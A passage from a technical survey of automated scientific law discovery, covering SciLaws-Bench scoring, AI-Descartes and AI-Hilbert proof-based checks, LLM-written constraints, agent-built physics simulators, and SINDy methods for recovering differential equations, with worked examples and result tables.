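Another simulator was based on the Keeling curve, a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The simulator's hidden law was an exponential curve. GPT-5.5 ran seven experiments, fitted both an exponential and a quadratic to the results, and submitted the quadratic, which received a structure score of 0.25.

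The mistake is easy to make. An exponential that matches the submitted quadratic in 1958, 1992 and 2026 stays within about 1.3 parts per million of it between those dates, while individual simulator readings for the same date differed by more than 3. By 2100, however, the quadratic gives 695 parts per million and the exponential about 840.

To measure how often a model chooses badly, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini produce 20 formulas for each of the 118 problems that use real data. The same model then picked the best formula from each group of five, and the best overall from those four. It could see the problem description, the training data and each candidate's code, but not the held-out data or any scores.

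In 60 percent of the groups of five, the model passed over a formula that was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity, and better on one of them. These choices were mistakes under any weighting of fit against validity. Only 12.7 percent of the overall winners were on the Pareto front of their 20 candidates, compared with 9.6 percent for a random pick.

Generating more candidate formulas improved the pool more than it improved the model's choices. When the pool grew from five formulas to 20, the best available fit score rose by 4.5 percentage points and the best available validity score by 5.3. The scores of the formulas the model chose rose by less than two points on either measure.

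Some of this gap would remain for any selector, because the "best available" formula is the one that turned out best on the held-out data, and nobody could always pick it beforehand. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and a stronger one might choose better. Still, the propose-and-test loop depends on keeping the right candidate, so choosing barely better than chance is a serious weakness. Someone building a world model may gain more from a better test than from another batch of formulas.

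### What the scores leave out

The benchmark covers only closed-form laws, which give one quantity directly from others. Torricelli's law is one, but the full model of the tank is not, because it also describes how the water level changes over time and responds to the valve. A high score is therefore evidence that a language model can supply parts of a formal world model, but little evidence that it can assemble them.

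Language models also do much of the marking. Five scientists independently marked a sample of submissions from nine of the models. GPT-5.4-mini, acting as judge, agreed with their majority on 92 percent of the validity checks. On structure, it gave exactly the same score in only 66.7 percent of cases but was within one level in 98.5 percent. The scientists disagreed with one another about as much. The averages are probably sound, but GPT-6's 42 percent is less certain because it depends on distinguishing the top level from the one below. GPT-5.4-mini is also one of the fourteen models under test, and a judge may overlook the kinds of error it makes itself. A later section on an insulin controller discusses this problem further.

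The validity checklists come from the scientific literature, so they are only as complete as that literature. A formula can satisfy every item and still be wrong, as most of the proton formulas were. A correct new law could also lose marks for breaking a rule that scientists currently accept.

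## AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert: checking a formula against known physics

SciLaws-Bench scores a formula's validity after the search ends. Researchers can also apply known physics during a search to discard bad candidates. The simplest checks take a few lines of algebra, while the most demanding require a proof that the formula follows from accepted laws.

### Quick checks

Two stars orbiting each other make a good test case, because Kepler's third law gives the right answer. If $d$ is the distance between the stars in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses relative to the Sun's, the orbital period in years is

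$$p = \sqrt{\frac{d^3}{m_1+m_2}}$$

In *AI Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021) searched for this law in real measurements. Several of the formulas they found fail quick checks.

One candidate formula for the solar system contained the sum $d^3+d$, which adds a volume to a length. A units check rejects this formula but would miss a wrong pure number, such as a missing factor of two. The check also requires the variables' units. When some are missing, *InsightSR* has a language model infer them from the problem description and then prunes formulas that conflict with them. A wrong guess could therefore remove the true law from the search.

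A *symmetry* check uses the fact that the period can't depend on which star is number one. It rejects a binary-star candidate containing $m_1^3m_2$, which changes when the labels are swapped. Applied strictly, it would also reject the best candidate, $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967m_1+m_2)}$, because the fitted constant isn't exactly 1. Yet it would pass this false formula:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{d^3}{2\sqrt{m_1m_2}}}$$

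When the two masses are similar, $2\sqrt{m_1m_2}$ is close to their sum. The formula comes within 0.6 percent of every binary-star period that Cornelio and colleagues list, about as close as Kepler's law. For the Earth and the Sun, it gives a year 17 times too long.

The mistake shows up in a *limiting case*. As one mass shrinks to zero, the true period approaches a value that depends on the other mass, while the false formula's period grows without limit. But a formula can be right in the limiting cases at both ends of a range and still be wrong in between.

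*Positivity* matters for quantities that can't be negative, such as the amount of gas that sticks to a surface. For methane on mica, one candidate formula was $P^2/(0.00895P^2+0.0934P-0.0860)$, where $P$ is the pressure. It matches every measurement to within 5 percent, but the lowest measured pressure was 2.7, and the formula predicts a negative amount of gas below about 0.85. A positivity check detects this error, but it wouldn't detect one that doubled every value.

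*Conservation* checks compare several equations at once. Suppose water drains from an upper tank into a lower one, and a search fits an equation to each tank separately. In the fitted equations, the upper tank loses $100\sqrt{h}$ litres a minute and the lower one gains $37+56h$, where $h$ is the depth in the upper tank in metres. At a depth of ten centimetres, the lower tank gains 11 litres a minute more than the upper tank loses, which violates conservation. Using the straight line for both tanks would satisfy the check, even though both equations would be wrong.

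### Proving a formula from axioms

AI-Descartes, the system that Cornelio and colleagues built, adds a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The user supplies *axioms*, statements that the prover takes as true. For two orbiting bodies, the main ones are:

$$m_1d_1=m_2d_2,\qquad d=d_1+d_2,\qquad F_g=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{d^2}$$

$$F_c=m_2d_2w^2,\qquad F_g=F_c,\qquad p=\frac{2\pi}{w}$$

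Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from each body to their common centre of mass, $F_g$ is the gravitational force, $F_c$ is the centrifugal force and $w$ is the angular speed. The first two equations give $d_2 = m_1d/(m_1+m_2)$. Setting the forces equal then gives $w^2=G(m_1+m_2)/d^3$, and combining this with the last equation gives Kepler's law.

Symbolic regression proposes formulas from the masses, distances and periods alone. The prover then tries to derive each formula from the axioms, or to refute it with values that satisfy the axioms but not the formula. None of the Kepler candidates could be derived, since even the best had a slightly wrong constant. AI-Descartes therefore also measures a *reasoning distance*, which shows how far a formula lies from what the axioms imply:

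$$\beta = \max_{x\in S}\frac{|f(x)-f_B(x)|}{|f_B(x)|}$$

The candidate is $f$, the function implied by the axioms is $f_B$, and $S$ covers every combination of inputs within the range of the data. The user doesn't have to work out $f_B$, because the prover can reason from the axioms directly.

| Data | Candidate for the period | Largest error on the data | Reasoning distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | $\sqrt{0.1319d^3}$ | 0.6% | 0.5% |
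| Solar system and exoplanets | $\sqrt{0.1319d^3/m_1}$ | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Solar system and exoplanets | $\sqrt{m_1^2m_2^3/d+0.1319d^3/m_1}$ | 16% | over 55,000% |
| Binary stars | $(\sqrt{d^3}+m_1^3m_2/\sqrt{d})/\sqrt{m_1+m_2}$ | 0.3% | prover ran out of time |
| Binary stars | $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967m_1+m_2)}$ | 0.5% | 0.2% |

(The constant 0.1319 appears because the first three rows give periods in thousands of days.)

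The third formula has an error of at most 16 percent at the measured points, but for other combinations of masses and distances within the same ranges, it is wrong by a factor of more than 550. The last formula fits the data slightly worse than the one above it but stays close to the theory over the whole range. The formula in the second row is much closer to the theory than to the data, so if the axioms are right, most of the 8 percent error comes from the measurements.

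The first formula leaves out both masses. It still works for the solar system because the Sun appears in every measurement and far outweighs each planet. To expose such gaps, AI-Descartes extends the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten and checks whether the reasoning distance grows. This test showed that the formula would fail for heavier bodies.

### Moving clocks and sticking gases

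Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a moving clock runs slow. Cornelio and colleagues had seven measurements of this effect from atomic clocks, at speeds of up to 36 metres a second. The search found that the slowdown, in parts per $10^{15}$, is about $0.00563v^2$, where $v$ is the speed in metres a second, but it didn't find Einstein's formula. The prover showed that this approximation stays within 2 percent of Einstein's formula from 37 metres a second to a third of the speed of light. At the speed of light, the clock would run at about half speed under the approximation but stop under Einstein's formula.

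The researchers then replaced the axiom that light always travels at the same speed with a "Newtonian" one, in which a moving source adds its own speed to the light's. The prover confirmed that the new axioms don't contradict one another. They imply that moving clocks run at the same rate as stationary ones. None of the formulas found from the data were compatible with these axioms, so the measurements ruled out the Newtonian theory.

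The adsorption case went less well. Irving Langmuir's theory describes gas molecules sticking to a surface that has a fixed number of sites, each with room for one molecule. When molecules arrive as fast as they leave, the amount on the surface is

$$\frac{S_0KP}{1+KP}$$

where $S_0$ is the number of sites and $K$ measures how strongly the gas sticks. Since both constants depend on the material, the prover asks only whether some positive values make a candidate follow from the axioms.

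For isobutane on silicalite, a porous mineral, the prover proved a candidate of this form, $P/(0.709P+0.157)$. The formula also passed all five quick checks on its sign, slope and limits, but at the lowest pressure it gives 0.34, while the measured value is 0.70. Candidates that match a version of the theory with two kinds of site had maximum errors of 10 and 14 percent, but the prover ran out of time on them. Choosing only proved formulas would therefore have meant choosing the isobutane candidate with the largest error. Of 14 candidates across the two materials, the prover proved two, disproved three and reached no answer on nine.

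### AI-Hilbert and its certificates

AI-Descartes uses the theory only after regression has generated candidate formulas, so it can't recover a law that the regression misses. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) introduces AI-Hilbert, a system that searches for the law and its proof together. It requires the axioms and the law to be polynomials, which are expressions built from variables by addition and multiplication.

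The tank shows how this works. Water leaves through a hole of area $a$ at speed $v$, and the outflow is $Q$. Conservation of energy gives $v^2-2gh=0$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The outflow is area times speed, so $Q-av=0$. Torricelli's law in polynomial form is $Q^2-2ga^2h=0$, which leaves out the unmeasured speed. Its proof is a single line:

$$Q^2-2ga^2h=(Q+av)(Q-av)+a^2(v^2-2gh)$$

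If the axioms hold, $Q-av$ and $v^2-2gh$ are both zero, so the left side is zero too. This line is a *certificate*, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets. In general, with each axiom written as an equation $E_j=0$ or an inequality $N_i\ge0$, a certificate for a polynomial $q$ has the form

$$q=\sum_j\beta_jE_j+\alpha_0+\sum_i\alpha_iN_i$$

The multipliers $\beta_j$ can be any polynomials. The $\alpha_i$ must be sums of squares, which can't be negative, so the certificate proves that $q\ge0$. If there are no inequalities, the $\alpha$ terms drop out and the certificate proves that $q=0$.

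AI-Hilbert chooses the $q$ that minimises the total error of $q$ on the data plus $\lambda$ times the distance from $q$ to the nearest polynomial that has a certificate. The user sets the weight $\lambda$ and so decides how much the theory counts relative to the measurements.

A wrong axiom can make this distance meaningless. If it contradicts the others, the axioms together imply every statement, including $-1\ge0$, and every law gets a distance of zero. Cory-Wright and colleagues therefore limit how many axioms a proof may use and use the data to choose between them. In one test, they gave AI-Hilbert five correct axioms for Kepler's law and a false one, an AI-Descartes formula that ignores the planet's mass. AI-Hilbert could use only five axioms and was given measurements of binary stars. It dropped the false axiom and recovered Kepler's law. Measurements of planets would have distinguished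 the false formula from Kepler's law much less clearly, because the false formula is nearly right for planets.

AI-Hilbert needs more data when an axiom is missing. It needed 46 noiseless data points to recover Kepler's law without the centre-of-mass axiom, and 71 without any axioms. With fewer points, it returned wrong polynomials that still fitted the data almost perfectly.

Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, try to work out the missing axiom itself. Their method starts from a law that can't be derived from the known axioms and looks for an equation that would complete the proof. In the tank, suppose the axiom $Q=av$ is missing. Combining Torricelli's law with the energy equation gives $(Q-av)(Q+av)=0$, so either $Q=av$ or $Q=-av$. The second solution would mean that water flows in through the drain, but the algebra can't exclude it. In a similar small example, *AI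 Noether* lists six pairs of axioms that each imply the same law.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) presents AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert as examples of the reasoning that automated science will need, but both are hard to scale. To derive the power that orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves, AI-Hilbert had to handle 416,392 candidate terms. Setting up the problem took four hours, although solving it took under seven seconds. The method also can't directly handle derivatives, which most models of change over time contain.

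### Constraints written by language models

Few fields have their axioms in a form that a theorem prover can read. Several systems from 2026 don't need such axioms, and instead use a language model to turn scientific knowledge into code that tests each formula. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model suggests rules, human experts compare them with the data, and the model writes the approved rules as a program. For the growth of *E. coli*, the rules include zero growth when there are no bacteria and a single temperature at which growth is fastest. Another rule excludes growth above 100°C, a limit so loose that a formula predicting growth at 80°C would pass.

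Their system, PG-SR, allows violations early in the search and penalises them more heavily as the search goes on. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, its error outside the range of the *E. coli* training data was about an eighth of LLM-SR's. When the researchers discarded every violating formula from the start, the error within that range barely changed, but the error outside it rose almost 190-fold. They attribute this to a less varied search, since an invalid formula can be a step towards a valid one.

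Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, retrain the language model during the search. Their system, PiT-PO, penalises mismatched units and terms that contribute little. For turbulence, it adds rules from fluid dynamics, such as the requirement that turbulent stresses vanish at a wall. It applies the physical penalties only once a formula fits reasonably well. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PiT-PO found the right structure for 34.2 percent of LLM-SRBench's rearranged equations, compared with 30.6 percent for LLM-SR using the same model. The best score in 2025 was 31.5 percent. In a separate test, removing the physical penalties made predictions worse, so the penalties account for at least part of the improvement.

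*Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) relies on the language model more heavily, using it in place of a domain expert to write the constraints for laws of material behaviour. One such constraint is that a material's response can't depend on the observer's point of view. If the model gets a constraint wrong, the search will favour formulas that satisfy the incorrect constraint.

### Checking simulators for implausible motion

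Agents can also write and test whole simulators. In *ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent turns a description of a scene into a plan, and another writes a program for an existing physics engine. After each run, fixed tests check the recorded motion for objects that jump across the scene in one time step, sink steadily, freeze, never settle or keep rattling against each other. A vision-language model describes the video, and a review agent compares this description with the recorded motion before requesting a repair.

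The researchers tested ChronoAgentic on 80 scenes from PhyWorldBench, a benchmark for physical realism in video. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 82.5 percent of the results fully correct, compared with 52.5 percent for the best of ten video generators. The comparison may favour ChronoAgentic because its visual reviewer comes from the same model family as the judge.

ChronoAgentic's internal review had accepted all 80 simulations, including the 14 that the judge then failed. In one of them, a cork bobs on water that is actually a rigid transparent block, and a formula supplies the buoyancy. The cork moves plausibly, but the water can't respond to it. Numerical errors are even harder to see. A crate with the wrong friction coefficient can slide smoothly and come to rest, which satisfies every motion test, and a judge watching the video can't see the coefficient. An engineer using the simulator to predict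 stopping distances would get the wrong answer.

### When the accepted theory is wrong

Every check in this section assumes that some accepted knowledge is true. If a physicist had given AI-Descartes only the Newtonian axioms for light, the prover would have rejected Einstein's formula and certified that motion does not slow clocks. Srivastava and colleagues give other cases in which theory had to change or may need to. Johannes van der Waals modified the ideal gas law to describe real gases, and standard models of the Big Bang still predict three times as much lithium as astronomers observe.

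One of AI-Hilbert's own results shows that a valid proof can lead to a false prediction. Take three quantities, $A$, $B$ and $C$, that can each be only $+1$ or $-1$. At least two must be equal, so the probabilities of a match satisfy

$$P(A=B)+P(A=C)+P(B=C)\ge1$$

AI-Hilbert derived this inequality from the axioms of probability and produced a certificate for it. Experiments on quantum particles violate the inequality. The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes that all three quantities have a joint probability distribution, and for these particles they don't.

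When theory is a penalty instead of an absolute rule, the search can still choose a formula that violates it if the formula fits the data well enough. Xiao and colleagues tested this by giving PG-SR the false rule that *E. coli* grows best at 15°C and pH 4, when the correct values were 37°C and pH 7. The results were about as good as with no rules. But in a separate experiment with correct rules, the rules dominated the search once the researchers had removed more than half of the data. Wrong rules could therefore do much more harm when measurements are scarce, which is also when modellers most need theory.

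## SINDy: recovering differential equations from measurements

Unlike AI-Hilbert, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) is designed for differential equations, which it finds from a record of how a system moved. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced it in 2016. The user lists terms that might appear in the equations, and SINDy selects a few of them and fits their coefficients. Because it only adds up terms from a fixed list, it can use ordinary least squares where PySR needs a genetic search.

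### From measurements to a matrix equation

SINDy stacks the measurements in a table $X$, with one row for each moment and one column for each variable. From these it estimates a second table, $\dot X$, which holds each variable's rate of change at each moment. It then builds the *term library* $\Theta(X)$, with one column for each candidate function, such as $x$, $x^2$ or $xy$, calculated from the measurements in each row. The method assumes that

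$$\dot X \approx \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

Each column of $\Xi$ contains the coefficients of one variable's equation. "Sparse" means that most of these coefficients are zero.

Least squares alone would give nearly every term a nonzero coefficient, because each one can absorb a little noise. SINDy therefore deletes the terms whose coefficients are smaller than a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms drop out. For one equation, in simplified Python:

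```python
def sparse_fit(Theta, rate, threshold):
    keep = list(range(Theta.shape[1]))        # start with every term
    while True:
        coef = least_squares(Theta[:, keep], rate)
        big = [j for j, c in zip(keep, coef) if abs(c) >= threshold]
        if big == keep:
            return dict(zip(keep, coef))
        keep = big
```

Fitting a constant and a square root to the tank's six outflow readings gave $0.4+99.6\sqrt{h}$. In one pass of this loop, a threshold of 1 removes the constant, because 0.4 is below it, and refitting the square-root term alone changes its coefficient from 99.6 to 100.

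The user chooses the threshold. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, warn that a high threshold deletes real dynamics, while a low one keeps terms that only fit the noise.

### Recovering the Lorenz equations

The usual test case is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection from 1963:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-10x+10y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=28x-y-xz,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=-\tfrac{8}{3}z+xy$$

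The motion of the Lorenz system is chaotic. The state circles one centre for a while, then switches to another at irregular intervals, and tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to different paths. A quadratic library has ten terms: $1, x, y, z, x^2, xy, xz, y^2, yz$ and $z^2$. Across the three equations, SINDy has to set 23 of the 30 coefficients to zero and estimate the other seven.

*A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) reports that JSINDy, an improved version of SINDy, found exactly the right seven terms both from 21 noise-free measurements of the state and from 200 noisy ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, about a quarter of the signal's.

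| Equation | Term | True coefficient | 21 exact measurements | 200 noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $dx/dt$ | $x$ | −10 | −10.008 | −9.607 |
| $dx/dt$ | $y$ | 10 | 10.006 | 9.689 |
| $dy/dt$ | $x$ | 28 | 28.073 | 29.122 |
| $dy/dt$ | $y$ | −1 | −1.012 | −1.239 |
| $dy/dt$ | $xz$ | −1 | −1.003 | −1.033 |
| $dz/dt$ | $z$ | −2.667 | −2.663 | −2.624 |
| $dz/dt$ | $xy$ | 1 | 1.001 | 0.999 |

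With noise, the coefficient of $y$ in the second equation is off by 24 percent and the others by about 4 percent or less.

These runs used a threshold of 0.5, which works because the smallest true coefficient is 1. But a coefficient's size depends on the units. Recording all three variables in units a tenth as large would make every reading ten times bigger and shrink the coefficients of $xz$ and $xy$ to 0.1 in size. The same threshold would then delete both products and leave a linear model, which can't be chaotic. Li and colleagues recommend rescaling the library's columns when their sizes differ greatly.

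A missing term can also spoil the coefficients of the terms that are present. Suppose the library contains only $1$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. For a long recording without noise, least squares gives approximately

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-10x+10y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-13x+10y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=0$$

The first equation is correct because the true equation has no product term. In the second, the coefficient of $x$ has the wrong sign because the $x$ and $y$ terms compensate for the missing $xz$ term. Thresholding can't help, because none of the remaining coefficients is small. In this model, $x$ and $y$ oscillate at a steady frequency and $z$ never changes. Anyone who simulated it would notice the error, but omissions with smaller effects are harder to spot.

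### Why noisy derivatives cause trouble

Sensors rarely measure rates of change directly. The simplest estimate is the difference between two successive readings, divided by the time $\Delta t$ between them. If each reading has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta t^2}$$

Halving the time step therefore quadruples the variance. A longer step reduces the noise but misses changes that happen between readings. In the tank, a gauge with an error of one centimetre, read every tenth of a minute, gives rates with a typical error of 14 centimetres a minute, while the water rises at only ten centimetres a minute with the valve shut.

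Smoothing the data first helps only partly. In *AutoSINDY*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) smoothed measurements of a damped harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring, before estimating its rates of change. Even so, 1 percent noise in the measurements caused a 45 percent error in the rates, and 5 percent noise caused a 224 percent error.

Noise also affects the library, as Fung (2025) explains in *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression*. Least squares treats the library columns as exact, but SINDy calculates them from the same noisy readings, and squaring or multiplying the readings can amplify their errors. In the simplest case, with a single linear term and noise a quarter as large as the variable's spread, least squares underestimates the coefficient by about 6 percent on average, however many readings there are.

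### The weak form

The *weak form* of SINDy avoids differentiating the data. It multiplies each equation by a smooth *test function* $\varphi(t)$ that is zero at both ends of a time window, and then integrates over the window. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the measurements to the test function:

$$-\int \varphi'(t)\,x(t)\,dt=\sum_j \xi_j\int \varphi(t)\,\theta_j(x(t))\,dt$$

Here $\theta_j$ is a library term and $\xi_j$ its coefficient. The derivative $\varphi'$ is known exactly because the user chose $\varphi$. Each test function gives one row of a new regression, and the thresholding works as before. Each integral combines many readings, so much of the noise averages out.

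In *Fourier Weak SINDy*, Chen, Fasel and Bizyaeva (2026) use sine waves as test functions and choose the frequencies that are strongest in the data. They tested the method on ten seconds of simulated Lorenz motion, sampled 1,000 times a second, with 20 noisy copies at each noise level. It found exactly the right terms every time at noise levels up to 25 percent. At 100 percent noise, its median coefficient error was around a tenth of the size of the true coefficients, whereas standard SINDy's was around ten times their size.

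The dense sampling probably helped. Fung notes that the weak form filters out fast changes, so it can remove real motion along with the noise unless the sampling is much faster than the motion.

### Ensembles and inclusion probabilities

An *ensemble* repeats the regression on many random subsets of the data. A term's *inclusion probability* is the share of these runs that keep it. In Fung's Lorenz tests, ensemble SINDy fitted 100 models and kept only terms with an inclusion probability of at least 0.6. Each final coefficient is the mean or median of its values across the runs, and the spread of those values estimates its uncertainty.

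The spread doesn't reveal mistakes that all the runs share. With the linear library for the Lorenz system, nearly every run on a long recording would give the $x$ term the same wrong sign, and the ensemble would assign that sign high confidence.

*Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (Zacchei, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) combines ensembles with the weak form and gives less weight to noisier recordings. In some tests, adding repeated cheap measurements to high-quality data gave results as good as or better than using the high-quality data alone.

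### Estimating the states and the equations together

Standard SINDy smooths the data before it has any equations, so the smoothing can't use the fact that the motion follows a law. JSINDy estimates the true path and the equations together, by minimising

$$\alpha\sum_i|x(t_i)-\text{reading}_i|^2+\beta\int\left|\frac{dx}{dt}-\Theta(x)\,\xi\right|^2dt$$

plus penalties on rough paths and large coefficients. The first term keeps the path close to the readings, and the second keeps it close to a solution of the equations. JSINDy alternates between improving the path and coefficients for a fixed set of terms and choosing a new set by thresholding.

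The path only has to satisfy the equations approximately. Some earlier methods required an exact solution, but Fung shows that, in a chaotic system, this requirement lets tiny numerical errors pull the path away from the data after a limited time. Fung's method, ODR-BINDy, also allows a small mismatch. It replaces the threshold with *Bayesian evidence*, which measures how well a set of terms explains the data after averaging over plausible coefficients. ODR-BINDy can therefore keep a real term that has a small coefficient.

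ODR-BINDy reliably recovered the Lorenz equations with up to 30 percent noise. It did better than ensemble SINDy and two other joint methods, even though Fung gave two of them an easier library and the third ten times as many readings. Fung didn't fully tune the competing methods, but the result is supported by a later test in *A joint optimization approach*, where ODR-BINDy was better than JSINDy at choosing the right terms for the Lorenz system.

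Both methods had difficulty with a damped oscillator. At 38 percent noise, JSINDy followed the motion closely but left out both small damping terms and included several false terms. At 10 percent noise, ODR-BINDy returned an oversimplified equation, even though its estimated path appeared to follow the data.

### Building the library automatically

Each of these methods requires someone to choose the library. Including every plausible term works poorly because many columns will be nearly interchangeable, so small errors can produce large changes in the coefficients.

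Basiri and Nicholson's AutoSINDy uses PySR to suggest terms. In their tests, it ran PySR on three random samples of 400 data points and collected every formula on the Pareto fronts. It then split the formulas into separate terms and went through these from simplest to most complex, discarding any term too closely correlated with one it had already accepted. The weak form of SINDy chose the final terms from those that remained.

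They compared five methods on six simulated systems, including a pendulum and a variant of the Lorenz system. The training data for each system contained 5,000 points along one path. They ran 20 repetitions at each of eight noise levels from 0 to 20 percent, for a total of 960 trials per method. A trial counted as a success if the equations predicted the rates of change along a new, noise-free path with $R^2$ above 0.99, which corresponds to a typical error below a tenth of the signal's spread. They also calculated a term score, which is the number of correct terms divided by the total number of correct, missed and extra terms.

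| Method | Success, all noise levels | Success at 5% noise | Success at 20% noise | Mean term score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSINDy | 89.7% | 91.7% | 67.5% | 0.78 |
| AutoSINDy without the weak form | 75.5% | 83.3% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Standard SINDy, large fixed library | 45.0% | 35.8% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Weak SINDy, same fixed library | 25.9% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 0.10 |
| PySR alone | 22.3% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 0.49 |

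At 20 percent noise, the weak form, which avoids computing derivatives from the data, made a large difference when the library was small but almost none when it was large. Reducing the library and avoiding derivatives therefore seem to work best together.

Good predictions again didn't guarantee the right structure. PySR alone succeeded half as often as standard SINDy but had twice its term score. Without noise, AutoSINDy's term score was 0.87, about what a model of the Lorenz system would get if it found all seven terms and added a false one. AutoSINDy's equations also predicted less well over time than the success rate suggests. When the researchers ran them forward for two seconds, $R^2$ stayed at 0.99 or above in only 65.8 percent of trials.

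The user chooses which operations PySR may combine, although Basiri and Nicholson describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the equations' form. They allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, cosine, squares and cubes, which were enough to write every true equation in the test. Without a square root, AutoSINDy couldn't have recovered Torricelli's law. Even if square roots were allowed, the correlation filter might remove $\sqrt{h}$, because it keeps the simpler of two highly correlated terms. Between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, the correlation between $h$ and $\sqrt{h}$ is 0.9999.

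### Drones and heat exchangers

Engineers often know part of a model. Li and colleagues use a small four-propeller drone as an example. Mechanics supplies the equations for how a rigid body moves and turns, so the researchers fix the known terms and coefficients in advance. SINDy then has to find the unknown forces, including the thrust from each motor, air drag and the damping from the rotors, so the library includes the motor inputs as well as the drone's state. The resulting model had the expected structure and made accurate predictions from noisy data.

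Those data came from a simulator that leaves out some of the faster aerodynamic effects, and the model assumes that wind is negligible and that the drone is not near the ground. The result is good evidence that the method can recover a simulator's equations, but weaker evidence that it can model a real drone in a gust.

Their second example is a thermosyphon, a ring-shaped heat exchanger in which temperature differences make fluid circulate. As heating increases, the fluid goes from rest to steady circulation and then to chaotic reversals of direction. A full simulation tracks the flow and temperature at every point, but Li and colleagues summarised them in three variables: the fluid's average angular momentum and two coordinates describing where the heat is concentrated. SINDy found equations for these variables that resemble the Lorenz system. The equations predicted the simulated rates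 of change better than a model derived by hand.

The equations also include the strength of the heating, so an engineer can calculate when the flow will change from one pattern to another. However, SINDy found the equations only after people had derived the three summary variables from a mathematical analysis of the flow.

### A pendulum without the sine, and a missing coordinate

*A joint optimization approach* includes a deliberate test of an inadequate library. A pendulum at angle $x$ obeys $d^2x/dt^2=-\sin x$ in suitable units. The simulated pendulum started almost upright, at three radians, and JSINDy received 100 noisy readings of its angle. Without a sine in the library, it produced these two models:

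$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-0.151x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-0.796x+0.086x^3$$

The linear model has the right period for these large swings, about 16 time units, but it gives the same period for a small swing, which actually takes 6.3. The cubic model is much better and follows the shape of the swings closely, but it fails if the pendulum goes over the top. After a full turn, the pendulum is hanging straight down again, so gravity should produce no acceleration. The cubic model predicts an acceleration of 16, while the real value never exceeds 1. Both models are sparse, and their coefficients don't show that a term is missing or how far the data extend.

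The right terms also depend on the choice of variables. A camera might record the pendulum's horizontal and vertical position instead of its angle. Li and colleagues point out that SINDy would then also have to learn the conversion between position and angle, and the equation would no longer be a single sine.

Sometimes a variable is missing altogether. In another test, JSINDy received noisy readings of the Lorenz system's $x$ and $y$ but none of $z$. It also received the information that a third variable existed. It constructed one and predicted $x$ and $y$ accurately for four more cycles, but its equations contained 16 terms instead of seven. More data on $x$ and $y$ couldn't have identified the true $z$. If $Z=kz$ for any nonzero constant $k$, then

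$$\frac{dy}{dt}=28x-y-\frac{1}{k}xZ,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=-\tfrac{8}{3}Z+kxy$$

and $x$ and $y$ move exactly as before. Measuring $z$ removes this ambiguity, and with all three variables recorded the Lorenz equations are uniquely determined, as the next section explains. For some other systems, even complete and noise-free measurements fit more than one equation.

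## The harmonic oscillator and other systems that several equations fit equally well

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring is a harmonic oscillator, one of the simplest moving systems in physics. Let $x$ be the weight's position and $y$ its velocity with the sign reversed, in suitable units. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x$$

and the point $(x,y)$ travels round a circle at constant speed. If it starts at a distance of 1 from the centre, every reading satisfies $x^2+y^2=1$. The following equations produce exactly the same motion from that start, whatever the value of $c$:

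$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y+c\,(x^2+y^2-1)\,x,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x+c\,(x^2+y^2-1)\,y$$

The bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, so the extra terms vanish there. Even a perfect, endless recording would give no information about $c$.

### A push off the circle

The value of $c$ matters as soon as something pushes the point off the circle. Let $r$ be its distance from the centre, so that $r^2=x^2+y^2$. Differentiating this and substituting the equations gives

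$$r\frac{dr}{dt}=x\frac{dx}{dt}+y\frac{dy}{dt}=c\,(r^2-1)\,r^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=c\,r\,(r^2-1)$$

If $c$ is negative, the distance shrinks when it is above 1 and grows when it is below 1, so the point returns to the circle. If $c$ is zero, the point stays at its new distance. If $c$ is positive, a point pushed outward keeps moving outward. The next table shows what happens after a push to $r=1.1$.

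| $c$ | $r$ after 0.5 time units | $r$ after 0.8 time units | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.03 | 1.02 | returns towards 1 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | stays at 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 2.67 | grows without bound by about 0.88 |

The last figure comes from solving the equation exactly, which gives $\tfrac12\ln(1.21/0.21)\approx0.88$, or about a seventh of the time the point takes for one lap.

Suppose the specification requires the distance to stay below 1.5 after such a push. A verifier could prove this for $c=-1$ and for $c=0$, but with $c=1$ the point passes 1.5 after about 0.58 time units. The safety verdict therefore depends on which model is used, and the original recording gives no basis for choosing because all three models fit it perfectly.

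### Exact data, limited data and imperfect models

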